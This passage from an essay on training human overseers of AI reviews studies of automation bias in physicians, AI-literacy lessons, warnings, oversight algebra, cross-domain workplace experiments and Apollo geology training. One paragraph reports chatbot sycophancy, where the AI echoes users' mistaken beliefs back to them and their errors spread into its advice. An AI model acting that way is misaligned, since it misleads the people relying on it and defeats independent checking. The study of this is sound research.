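share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

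which here gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495) = 0.154.

Trainees can learn a lot by changing one number at a time. If the alarm caught every problem, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only to 17 per cent. Raising the specificity to 99 per cent instead would increase that share to 48 per cent. If the only change were that 10 per cent of cases had the problem, 67 per cent of alarms would be correct. A hospital that uses the tool on emergency patients may therefore find its alarms far more reliable than one that uses it for routine screening, even though both bought it based on the same test results.

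Alarms can be useful even when 85 per cent of them are false. If the chance of a problem is 15 per cent when an alarm sounds, compared with 1 per cent overall, an overseer who checks every alarm will find a real problem about once in every six or seven. Among cases with no alarm, the overseer would have to check about 940 to find one. But an overseer who sees five or six false alarms for each real one may begin to dismiss them all.

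The ten missed problems are harder to deal with. If the tool got worse and missed twenty, an overseer who rechecked a hundred cases it hadn't flagged would probably still find nothing wrong. Detecting this change requires results from thousands of cases, so a syllabus should teach overseers that their own experience with the tool cannot show that it rarely misses problems.

### Learning not to redo the work

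Domain experts asked to oversee a task may redo it themselves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, observed this in workshops with twelve students and researchers from computer science and psychology, all of whom had graded student work before. Participants were given a sample solution and had 20 minutes to check an AI model's marks on 82 exam or exercise answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers explained that university rules required a human overseer to confirm the marks and identify possible errors.

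Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found they could not mark them all and that the AI saved them no work. One understood that the job was oversight but "reverted to old habits of grading exams" because the answers were laid out like an exam. Participants said they felt frustrated, bored or useless.

After discussion, all four groups preferred to check only some of the answers, but they disagreed about which ones. One suggestion was to check unusual answers and those given zero or full marks, because the AI seemed more likely to make mistakes on these. One group wanted to find students whom the AI might have failed unfairly. Participants also considered choosing whichever answers were easiest or most enjoyable to check.

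The choice of which answers to check determines which errors an overseer can find. One participant mostly checked answers that had full marks and felt bad about it, since the only possible correction was to take marks away. Someone who works this way will never help a student whom the AI marked too harshly. Checking the easy answers is even worse if the AI's mistakes are mostly in the hard ones.

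The workshops can't show that selective checking catches more errors, because Faas and colleagues were studying interface design and did not report how many errors participants found. The sample was also narrow, with twelve people recruited through the researchers' own universities. Marking everything again was reasonable at first, because participants knew almost nothing about the model's weaknesses. One said that more information about the system would have made overseeing it easier. A course could provide that information and then have trainees practise choosing what to check under time pressure.

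Some overseers have to check everything. A radiologist who must report on every scan, for example, would need to learn to read each one with the same care, whether or not the tool flagged it. A syllabus should therefore state which kind of checking the job requires.

All four groups also wanted to understand how the AI reached its marks. Their paper designs included confidence scores and highlighting for the parts of an answer that had affected the mark. One participant proposed starting with the answers the AI was least confident about. This is sensible if the AI makes more errors when its confidence is low, but the head-CT example showed that such scores can be badly calibrated. Mistakes made with high confidence would come last, and the overseer might never reach them.

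Other explanations have similar limits. Highlighting can direct an overseer to a sentence in a student's answer, but it doesn't establish that the sentence deserves a mark. A written justification may be fluent and still wrong, so trainees should practise checking it against the original answer. How the AI is presented can also affect judgement. One group designed a chatbot with a human-like name, and another added a penguin that danced or smiled at good answers. Faas and colleagues caution that a human-like AI may help overseers feel connected to it but could also make them more biased.

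Finally, overseers need to learn when correcting an output is not enough. They can change the mark if the AI misreads one student's answer, but if it misreads the same point in ten answers, its marking instructions are probably at fault, and someone has to fix them and run the whole batch again. The alarm in the earlier example should sound in about 6 per cent of cases, so a rate of 12 per cent over a thousand cases is very unlikely to be due to chance. The training should specify what rate to report, whom to tell and who can stop the system during an investigation.

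## Does AI training make domain experts better overseers?

Domain experts catch more AI errors than other people do, but they still accept many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

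Expertise made less difference in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors and members of the public on tutoring decisions. When the AI showed only a label and the label was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for members of the public. When the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Employers hope that AI training will help experts catch more of these errors. This could be tested by training some experts and not others, then counting the AI errors each group catches, but there seems to be no published trial of this kind with working professionals. The nearest evidence comes from trials in which every physician had taken a course, and from experiments that gave a lesson or a warning to randomly chosen pupils, students and members of the public.

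### Three trials with AI-trained physicians

All three trials took place in Pakistan. Physicians worked through written descriptions of patients, and reviewers marked their reasoning against a rubric.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a study that recruited 60 licensed physicians between December 2024 and May 2025, of whom 58 finished. All had taken 20 hours of training that included how to recognise when the AI was wrong, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose staff led the study. They had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Half could use the language model GPT-4o and conventional resources, while the other half had only conventional resources. The physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4 per cent on average, against 42.6 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence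 interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case.

GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. The physicians must therefore have rejected some of its better answers, or asked in ways that produced worse ones.

The next trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured the effect of bad advice. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course, each diagnosed six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Its first-choice diagnoses were right 76.1 per cent of the time,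 compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

Only half the cases contained errors, so if the other cases were unaffected, the overall drop of 14 points means a drop of about 28 points on the faulty cases. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger still among those who did.

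The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias, but some of it would have occurred even if the physicians had spotted every error. The comparison group had a sound recommendation to consult in every case, whereas a physician who rejected a faulty one had to work out the case without help. In the earlier trial, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points. Losing that benefit in three of the six cases would lower the average by 13.75 points, almost exactly the drop in this trial. The match may be a coincidence, since the trials used different physicians and delivered the advice differently. But without a group that had no AI advice, there is no way to tell how much of the drop came from following bad advice and how much from lacking good advice. The mammogram figures have the same weakness because they compare correct suggestions with incorrect ones, not with no suggestions.

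In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

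The traffic light shows physicians where to look, so the gain doesn't mean they became better at finding errors unaided. The gain also depends on the models that produce the rating. Other models can probably spot an error a researcher has planted, but a mistake that all three share would get a green light. Because the physicians received the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, the trial can't show which of them helped.

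### Why these trials do not measure training

LUMS describes training in how to evaluate AI outputs as essential for safe adoption. That may be right, but its trial did not test that claim. Physicians who had never taken the course might have gained just as much from GPT-4o.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier American trial, randomised 50 physicians who had no such course to work with or without a language model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. One explanation researchers proposed was that the physicians lacked skill and experience in prompting. The gain in Pakistan was 27.5 points, but using the American physicians as the missing untrained group would not prove that the 20 hours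 of training helped.

Most of the contrast, however, comes from the physicians who had no AI. They scored 74 per cent in the American trial and 42.6 per cent in Pakistan. With AI, the trained physicians in Pakistan scored 71.4 per cent, no better than the 76 per cent scored by the untrained physicians in the American trial. A physician who would score 43 per cent unaided can gain much more from good advice than one who would score 74. The countries and the versions of the model also differed, and the American figures are medians while the Pakistani ones are means.

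The benefit of AI also varies widely between other trials, which adds to the doubt. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. The model reduced the time per case in rheumatology but did not improve accuracy.

| Trial | AI course beforehand | What the researchers varied | Adjusted difference in score |
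|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 58 physicians | Everyone | Access to GPT-4o | +27.5 points |
| Pakistan, 44 physicians | Everyone | Errors in half the advice | −14.0 points |
| Pakistan, 72 physicians | Everyone | Accuracy cues | +7.6 points |
| United States, 50 physicians | No one | Access to a language model | +2 points, not significant |

To measure the effect of training, researchers could randomise physicians to take the course either before or after the test and give everyone the same mix of sound and faulty advice. The trial could be modest in size. Suppose untrained physicians catch 44 per cent of planted errors and training raises this to 60 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, each group would need about 150 decisions on faulty advice, for example from 50 physicians who each see three planted errors. In practice, the trial would need somewhat more physicians,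 because decisions by the same physician tend to be similar.

### Experiments that randomised a lesson

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, did randomise the teaching, though with Estonian pupils in their last year of school. One group read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other read only a short general introduction. The 36 pupils in the analysis were then given eight maths puzzles with no time limit. Each puzzle came with an answer from ChatGPT that they could accept or reject, and four of the answers were wrong.

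Pupils who had read the full text accepted 48.7 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also ignored 36.8 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 19.1 per cent, a statistically significant difference.

The lesson seems to have made pupils more suspicious in general without helping them see which answers deserved suspicion. Pupils who had the full lesson rejected 51.3 per cent of wrong answers and 36.8 per cent of right ones, while those without it rejected 44.1 and 19.1 per cent. The signal detection measure of how well pupils told right answers from wrong ones, d′, was about 0.37 with the lesson and about 0.73 without it. Overall, pupils with the lesson correctly accepted or rejected answers 57 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for those without it.

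These figures are rough because they are group averages from very few pupils. The researchers also dropped five participants who had skimmed the full text in under 30 seconds, which may have left a more diligent group than random assignment would have. The lesson was also short, with pupils spending an average of 4.3 minutes on it. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which people who read a short text accepted less wrong AI advice. In one of them, by Morrill and Noetel, people who read a five-minute text also rejected less correct advice. Brief lessons can evidently work in some settings, but trainers cannot assume that they will.

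Practice may matter more than explanation. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a useful answer, judging the result and revising the prompt. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, half of which left out important information.

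Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the poor prompts, while those who did not attend accepted 66.7 per cent. The groups accepted good prompts at similar rates, 74.4 per cent with the workshop and 79.2 per cent without it. After using a poor prompt, 59.2 per cent of the workshop group asked a follow-up question, compared with 27.9 per cent of the other group. The workshop group also judged the correctness of the chatbot's answers better and had modestly higher final scores. If rejecting a poor prompt counts as a catch, d′ was about 0.62 with the workshop and 0.38 without it, the opposite of the Estonian pattern.

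These results also call for caution. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Of the 116 pupils in the analysis, 76 had attended the workshop; another 27 attended but missed the test. The difference between the effects on poor and good prompts was not statistically significant. The pupils were also 13-year-olds learning to question a chatbot about science, a very different setting from a physician's care of patients.

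Training can also change the advice that people get. A chatbot may repeat a user's mistaken belief back to them, which is called sycophancy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that when users' errors spread into the AI's answers, both the advice and the users' final results got worse. Teaching people about AI and prompting reduced the direct copying of their wrong rankings but did not stop their errors from spreading. An overseer who tells a chatbot which diagnosis they favour before asking for its opinion might mistake repetition of their own view for independent confirmation. A course can teach people to ask for the chatbot's opinion before giving their own, but the experiment suggests that such habits solve only part of the problem.

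### Warnings

A warning costs far less than a course. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which non-experts judged whether images of tissue showed a fictitious disease. The right answer depended on which of two colours covered more of the image. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on ten, all of the same type.

The first experiment involved 175 university students. Those who read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13 per cent of the images where its advice was bad. The error rate was 20 per cent among students who read that 80 per cent of recommendations were correct, and 29 per cent among those who received no figure. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error rather than the accuracy. Their data support this less firmly than the averages suggest, because the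 difference between the two wordings was not significant. The only significant difference was between the "20 per cent wrong" group and the group that received no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted images.

In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors from about 30 to 17 per cent. When Vicente and Matute repeated the test with new participants, the warning hardly helped. People who saw the warning made errors on 32 per cent of the images with bad advice, compared with 35 per cent for those who did not. The repeat also included a group with no AI, which made errors on only 4 per cent of these images, so the bad advice clearly did harm.

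The warning may still have had a delayed benefit. Once the AI was off, participants who had seen the warning made errors on 15 per cent of images of the same type, compared with 24 per cent for the unwarned group and 6 per cent for those who had never had AI advice. Only the unwarned group still did significantly worse than the group without AI.

In the last experiment, people followed the bad advice even though more than 80 per cent of those with AI help said they had noticed errors. On average, those with AI help estimated its error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true 16.7 per cent. Knowing how often a system fails helps in deciding whether to buy it, but an overseer has to recognise which output is wrong. In these experiments, participants could have done so by noticing that the AI always failed on one type of image.

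### Confidence and detection

People who know more about AI may overrate how well they work with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants scored three points above the norm but overestimated their scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately. In two experiments with about 500 participants, most rarely sent more than one prompt per question and often accepted the first answer, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

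This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a course would make anyone overconfident. People who already overrate themselves may be more likely to call themselves AI-literate. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues that points the opposite way. Clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely than the most familiar clinicians to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation. Either way, asking people how well they understand AI is a poor way to choose overseers. In the French school, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot.

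Few studies directly measure how many errors experts catch. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but didn't mention the planted errors.

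The experts caught 44 per cent of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the AI's correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. They caught 51 per cent of scores that were too generous and 40 per cent of those that were too harsh. They caught 29 per cent of two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors.

About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were planted errors. If an AI were wrong in only 5 per cent of 1,000 outputs, experts with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch 22 errors, miss 28 and raise 95 false alarms.

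The experts seldom changed their ratings after seeing the AI's scores. They revised 21 per cent of ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 per cent where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But the experts had given their own ratings before seeing the AI's, so a person who spotted a planted error had good reason to leave their rating alone. Reluctance to revise protected the experts against bad advice but also kept them from using much of the good advice. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the experts' average error still fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw those scores, though some of that improvement may have come from rating the same videos twice.

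The same reluctance would be dangerous in a job where the AI's output takes effect unless someone intervenes, because doubting an output does not stop it. A course for such a job would therefore need to have trainees practise overriding the system, and a test would need to record whether they override it.

### What can an overseer add if the AI scores higher alone?

Even a well-trained overseer may make a very good system's results worse. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures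 were 80 and 47 per cent. If the physicians had been overseeing the AI, many of their corrections could have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

A little algebra shows when that happens. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. H and F are again the shares of wrong and right outputs that the overseer rejects. Suppose the overseer replaces each rejected output with their own answer, which is right with probability r. Then

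change in accuracy = e × H × r − (1 − e) × F × (1 − r)

The first term is the errors that the overseer fixes, and the second is the correct answers that the overseer spoils. Oversight raises accuracy only if

H ÷ F > (1 − e)(1 − r) ÷ (e × r)

In Microsoft's figures for the hard cases, e is 0.17 and r is 0.36, so an overseer would have to reject wrong outputs at least 8.7 times as often as right ones to avoid lowering accuracy. For the emergency cases, the threshold is 4.5. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study rejected planted errors 4.4 times as often as correct scores. Overseers who did the same would leave accuracy roughly unchanged on the emergency cases and lower it by about 2.6 percentage points on the hard ones.

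This combines results from very different tasks, and it assumes that physicians are equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is. But it shows what training would have to achieve. On the hard cases, raising the share of errors caught from 44 to 80 per cent would still leave oversight slightly harmful. Cutting false alarms from 10 to 4 per cent would make it slightly helpful, even if physicians caught no more errors. A lesson like the one in Estonia, which made people reject more of the AI's output, right or wrong, would be very poor preparation for these cases.

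The result is different if the overseer sends a doubtful output to a colleague or orders another test instead of substituting their own answer. A false alarm then takes extra time but doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. The formula also counts every mistake equally, even though one missed brain bleed can do more harm than many unnecessary second looks.

Defenders of human oversight also point to rare failures, which an average score can hide. A simulated case, for example, would not reveal that a technical fault had kept scans from reaching the AI server. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a more common weakness. The models evaluated were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities to consider before reaching it. Human overseers may not catch such failures either. Dratsch's radiologists accepted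 many wrong suggestions after only ten correct ones, and an overseer may see thousands of correct outputs before a serious error.

Humans can also miss errors that an AI catches. In one video that Dong and colleagues used, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI judge noticed the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it.

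The argument that experts notice context the AI misses has better support. Qazi's team found that physicians outperformed GPT-4o in 31 per cent of cases, although the model scored higher on average. Qazi reports that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. If the physicians' average lead in those cases was 10 points, always choosing the better of the two would score about 3 points higher than the model alone. The physicians scored 11.5 points lower than the model, so their problem was knowing when to depart from it.

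*Artificial Intelligence: Promise or Pitfalls?*, a case report from perioperative medicine, describes a medical team that asked ChatGPT about a patient on blood thinners without mentioning that the dose was a low one, meant to prevent clots rather than treat them. ChatGPT cited studies of patients on the higher dose, and the team concluded that the patient should stay on the current treatment and did not need a filter to catch clots. Consultants noticed the discrepancy between the doses. ChatGPT could hardly have found it without being told the patient's dose, and spotting it took medical knowledge more than knowledge of AI. The experts' advantage may shrink as AI systems gain access to patients' records and, like MAI-DxO, ask questions.

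DHInsights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026) covers another study in *Science*, in which a language model outperformed physicians on several clinical tasks. Co-author Peter Brodeur said the team was not suggesting that AI was ready to replace physicians, and the team called for trials in real patient care.

Human oversight is needed for authority and accountability, whether or not the AI scores higher than the overseer. Someone must be able to stop a faulty system, and patients need someone who will answer for a decision. The report on the blood-thinner case concludes that physicians must remain accountable for reviewing what the AI produces. But holding physicians accountable does not make them able to catch errors, and blaming them for mistakes they could not have noticed does not make patients safer. A hospital could instead give the overseer full authority to suspend the tool, but expect them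 to override single outputs mainly when they know something the AI does not, such as the dose a patient is taking.

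## Is it faster to teach engineers the domain?

There seems to be no published trial comparing how long it takes to train engineers and domain experts to do the same oversight job well. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how developers oversee software agents, finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in investigations, lists several questions that nobody has yet addressed, including the minimum an overseer must know about language models.

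The available evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments on people working outside their own field and from the Apollo programme, which taught geology to pilots and flying to scientists. It suggests teaching AI to domain experts is faster when the job is mainly to judge individual outputs. For a mainly technical job, such as watching for faults across a hospital's AI tools, the engineer probably has less to learn.

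### The case for each route

A domain expert already has the knowledge that takes longest to acquire. Learning to read head CTs takes years, while the AI knowledge a radiologist needs for one tool might take only a few weeks to learn. The expert often also has the licence and standing to overrule an output. But there is little evidence so far that AI courses make experts catch more errors. Experts may also go back to doing the task themselves, like the graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops who marked every answer again.

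Engineers already know how to test whether scores are miscalibrated or whether a new scanner has changed the images a model receives. Gaube and colleagues give developers who monitor technical functions against benchmarks as one example of oversight staff. When a vendor replaces the model, an engineer may also need less retraining than a physician. Engineers would need to learn only enough medicine to judge what one tool produces, but nobody can say in advance how much that is. An engineer who had studied hundreds of bleeds could still be misled by the scan of a patient who has had brain surgery.

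The closest thing to a comparison of the two kinds of knowledge is a software study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), which gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants resolved the silent defects in 10 of 36 tasks at first and 18 of 35 later, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Those with more skill in Python, the language of the tasks, oversaw the agent more effectively, but experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

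That result favours people who know the work over people who know the tool, but it is a correlation in a small sample. Someone can also use agents often without understanding how they fail. And because Python is an engineer's skill, the result can't show how an engineer would do in a hospital.

Domain expertise is not always enough either. The survey of AI in investigations cites a small study in which expert reviewers accepted fake reports on cyber threats as often as real ones.

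### Technologists and marketers at IG

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG Group, a British online trading firm, that tested how far AI can help people do someone else's job. The job was that of the firm's web analysts, who write articles about investing for its website. The experiment compared the web analysts with marketing specialists, who worked in a neighbouring field, and with software developers and data scientists who had no background in marketing or writing. Everyone outlined an article and then wrote it, and access to the firm's AI tool was randomly assigned.

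*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives the sizes of the groups, which total 78 people. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026).

| Group | People | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
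| Marketing specialists | 26 | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 40 | 3.02 | 4.05 | About 3.4 |

With AI, the marketers and technologists both matched the web analysts at outlining, but only the marketers matched them at writing. The technologists' articles scored about 3.4 with or without AI. Across the groups, AI cut writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

Interviews reported in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) suggest one reason is that the technologists often made the AI's drafts worse. They cut promotional language because they did not see its purpose, shortened articles below the length that ranks well in search engines, and removed calls to action. One data scientist admitted to having "added random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. Others pasted in the AI's text unchanged, according to Harvard Business Review. An overseer can fail in the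 same two ways, by making good output worse or by approving everything.

The task partly resembled oversight because participants had to decide what to keep and what to change in an AI's draft, but they had to produce an article rather than decide whether to approve one. Nobody planted errors in the drafts or counted how many each group caught. IG's executives scored the results for clarity and competence, which are more subjective than whether someone missed a bleed. Overseeing might also take less skill than writing. Many people who couldn't write a good contract can notice that one lacks a termination clause.

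The samples were small too. If the random draw split the web analysts evenly, the standard for expert work with AI is based on about six people. More importantly, nobody taught the technologists anything about marketing, so the experiment shows where an engineer starts but not how long it takes to catch up. Olga Pirog, who led AI work at IG, concluded from it that training should teach people what makes an article good and spend less time having them write hundreds of drafts. If that works for overseers, an engineer could learn to judge a scan in less time than it takes to become a radiologist, but the experiment did not test this.

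### Consultants doing data science

An earlier experiment tested the opposite move, from general business work into technical work. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues compared 480 consultants at BCG with a benchmark group of 44 of the firm's data scientists. BCG (2024) reports that consultants with AI reached 86 per cent of the data scientists' score at writing code, 49 percentage points more than consultants without it.

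One task was much closer to oversight than anything at IG, because participants had to check and correct statistical analyses that ChatGPT had produced. According to BCG, consultants with AI help scored 12 points below the data scientists and 20 points above consultants without it. On another task they fell nearly 25 points short and, misled by the AI, made the same kind of error more often than the control group. BCG sells advice on adopting AI and ran the study with researchers from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both had an interest in favourable results, which makes the unfavourable ones more persuasive.

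Domain experts therefore can't get technical judgement from a chatbot, just as IG's technologists couldn't get a marketer's judgement from one. The consultants also learned little from using the AI. When they later took a knowledge test without it, they did no better than colleagues who had never had its help (Fortune, 2024). Both experiments date from 2024 or so, and current models would produce better drafts and code, but a software developer editing a better draft still wouldn't know which cuts would ruin it.

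### Can AI tutoring shorten the engineer's route?

People can learn from AI when the task forces them to think about its output. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at a large teaching hospital in China. Master's students in medical sciences who had never learned to read scans had to decide whether a growth in the lung was cancerous.

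In the first experiment, 336 students heard a one-hour lecture and then attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In half the workshops, the instructor's material included an AI system's output, which outlined the growth, measured it and gave a probability of cancer. The other workshops covered similar information without the AI. Every student then judged 30 scans, half of them cancerous, and students were again randomly assigned to see the AI's output or not during this test. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established which growths were cancerous.

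| AI in the workshop | AI in the test | Scans judged correctly | Change in share of cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | – |
| No | Yes | 75% | −9 points |
| Yes | No | 71% | −5 points |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | +5 points |

The best group came close to experienced radiologists, whose accuracy on comparable scans was 78 to 93 per cent according to He and colleagues. Students who had AI in the workshop or the test, but not both, became more accurate mainly by raising fewer false alarms. They also missed more cancers (last column), which a hospital would not notice if it looked only at accuracy. The changes of five points in either direction are only weakly significant.

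The experiment also included a small test of oversight, because the AI was wrong on five of the 30 scans. Students who saw its output only in the test rejected its answer on 67 per cent of the scans it got wrong and 23 per cent of those it got right. For students who had also trained with it, the figures were 65 and 16 per cent. Training with the tool therefore made students less likely to reject its correct answers (F) and hardly changed how often they caught its mistakes (H), which raises d′ from about 1.2 to about 1.4.

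The students who trained with the AI were still not useful overseers of it. On an average set of 30 scans, they corrected about 3.3 of its five errors but changed four of its 25 right answers to wrong ones. They scored 81 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the AI alone.

The second experiment, with 240 new students, tested whether the benefit of AI lasted after it was removed. On the last 15 scans, which everyone judged unaided, students who had never had AI were right 78 per cent of the time. Those who had seen its output on the first 15 scans scored 88 per cent. A third group, whose workshop had shown only the outline and the probability, scored 82 per cent. He and colleagues think this AI differs from generative AI because students still have to look at the scan and decide, whereas people can copy generated text without thinking. That would explain why BCG's consultants learned so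 little from similar exposure.

This is partly encouraging for an engineer who wants to oversee a medical tool, because a beginner can learn one narrow judgement quickly and the tool's output makes good teaching material. But the students had already studied medicine, which an engineer has not. Both workshops lasted 25 minutes, so the AI did not shorten the training, though it raised students' gains by three or four points. Nobody tested the students again weeks later. Sorting lung growths into two classes is also only a small part of a radiologist's work.

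Engineers who all learned from the same AI might make the same mistakes. He and colleagues simulated committees of three students who decided by majority vote. Committees of students who had AI only in the workshop were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 80 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Committees of students who had no AI were right 70 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 76 per cent. The shortfall is only slightly larger with AI teaching, but it means a second opinion from someone with the same tutor adds less than one might expect.

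### Apollo: pilots taught geology, scientists taught to fly

NASA faced a similar choice in the 1960s and eventually tried both approaches. Scientists wanted at least one experienced researcher in each lunar crew, while operations staff wanted every member to be a skilled pilot who could finish the mission alone. NASA could not find anyone who was both, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, Apollo Explorer's history of the lunar missions. In 1962 the flight operations manager Christopher Kraft argued for choosing people who could handle emergencies and then teaching them subjects such as geology. NASA took this approach for the early missions.

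The first 29 astronauts began a geology course in February 1964. *Astronaut Training Program in Geology and Geophysics* (Foss and Chidester, 1966) lists 135 classroom hours and 14 field trips that took 41 days. At eight classroom hours a day, this comes to about 58 working days, or 12 weeks. NASA spread the course over 21 months because the astronauts had other work. The emphasis shifted away from the classroom during the course, with lessons falling from 56 hours in the first phase to 36 in the third, according to *Geology Training of Astronauts Prior to Apollo Crew Selection* (McKay, 2008).

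Crews assigned to a landing then trained for their own site. *Keys to Success of Geologic Training of Apollo Astronauts* (Lofgren, 2008) reports that the crews of Apollo 15, 16 and 17 each did 16 to 18 field exercises of two or three days over 18 months. Some exercises resembled a planted-error test. Geologists blasted craters into a volcanic field in Arizona and, according to the Los Angeles Times, trucked in pale crystalline rocks from near Pasadena to make sure astronauts could pick out the kind of rock the geologists most wanted from the Moon.

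The training's success depended on how it was taught as well as how many hours it took. *Science Training History of the Apollo Astronauts* (Phinney, 2015) draws on interviews with many of those involved. Harrison Schmitt, a geologist who became an astronaut, thought some of the early lectures were filler. The pilots complained about memorising the names of minerals, and in debriefings after field trips they struggled to organise what they had seen. Schmitt thought the real learning began on a trip the Apollo 13 crew took with Lee Silver, an experienced field geologist and gifted teacher, during their holidays and at their own expense.

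The results impressed the geologists. William Muehlberger, who led the later training, estimated that the astronauts on the last missions had the equivalent of a master's degree in geology, according to the Jackson School of Geosciences (2019). The two pilots who explored the Apollo 16 site expected volcanic rock but found breccias, which are made of fragments fused together. James Head, who had helped plan the astronauts' routes, thought they coped well. Most of these judgements come from people who had trained the astronauts, and no one compared the pilots with geologists on the same terrain.

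The nearest thing to a comparison came on Apollo 17, when Schmitt noticed orange soil at the edge of a crater and took a careful set of samples in about five minutes. Gordon Swann, a government geologist who had taught the crews, doubted that training could have prepared any other astronaut to do that, and credited Schmitt's doctorate and years of experience. On this account, a few months of good teaching prepared pilots for planned work and some surprises, but not to handle an unexpected find as well as a specialist would.

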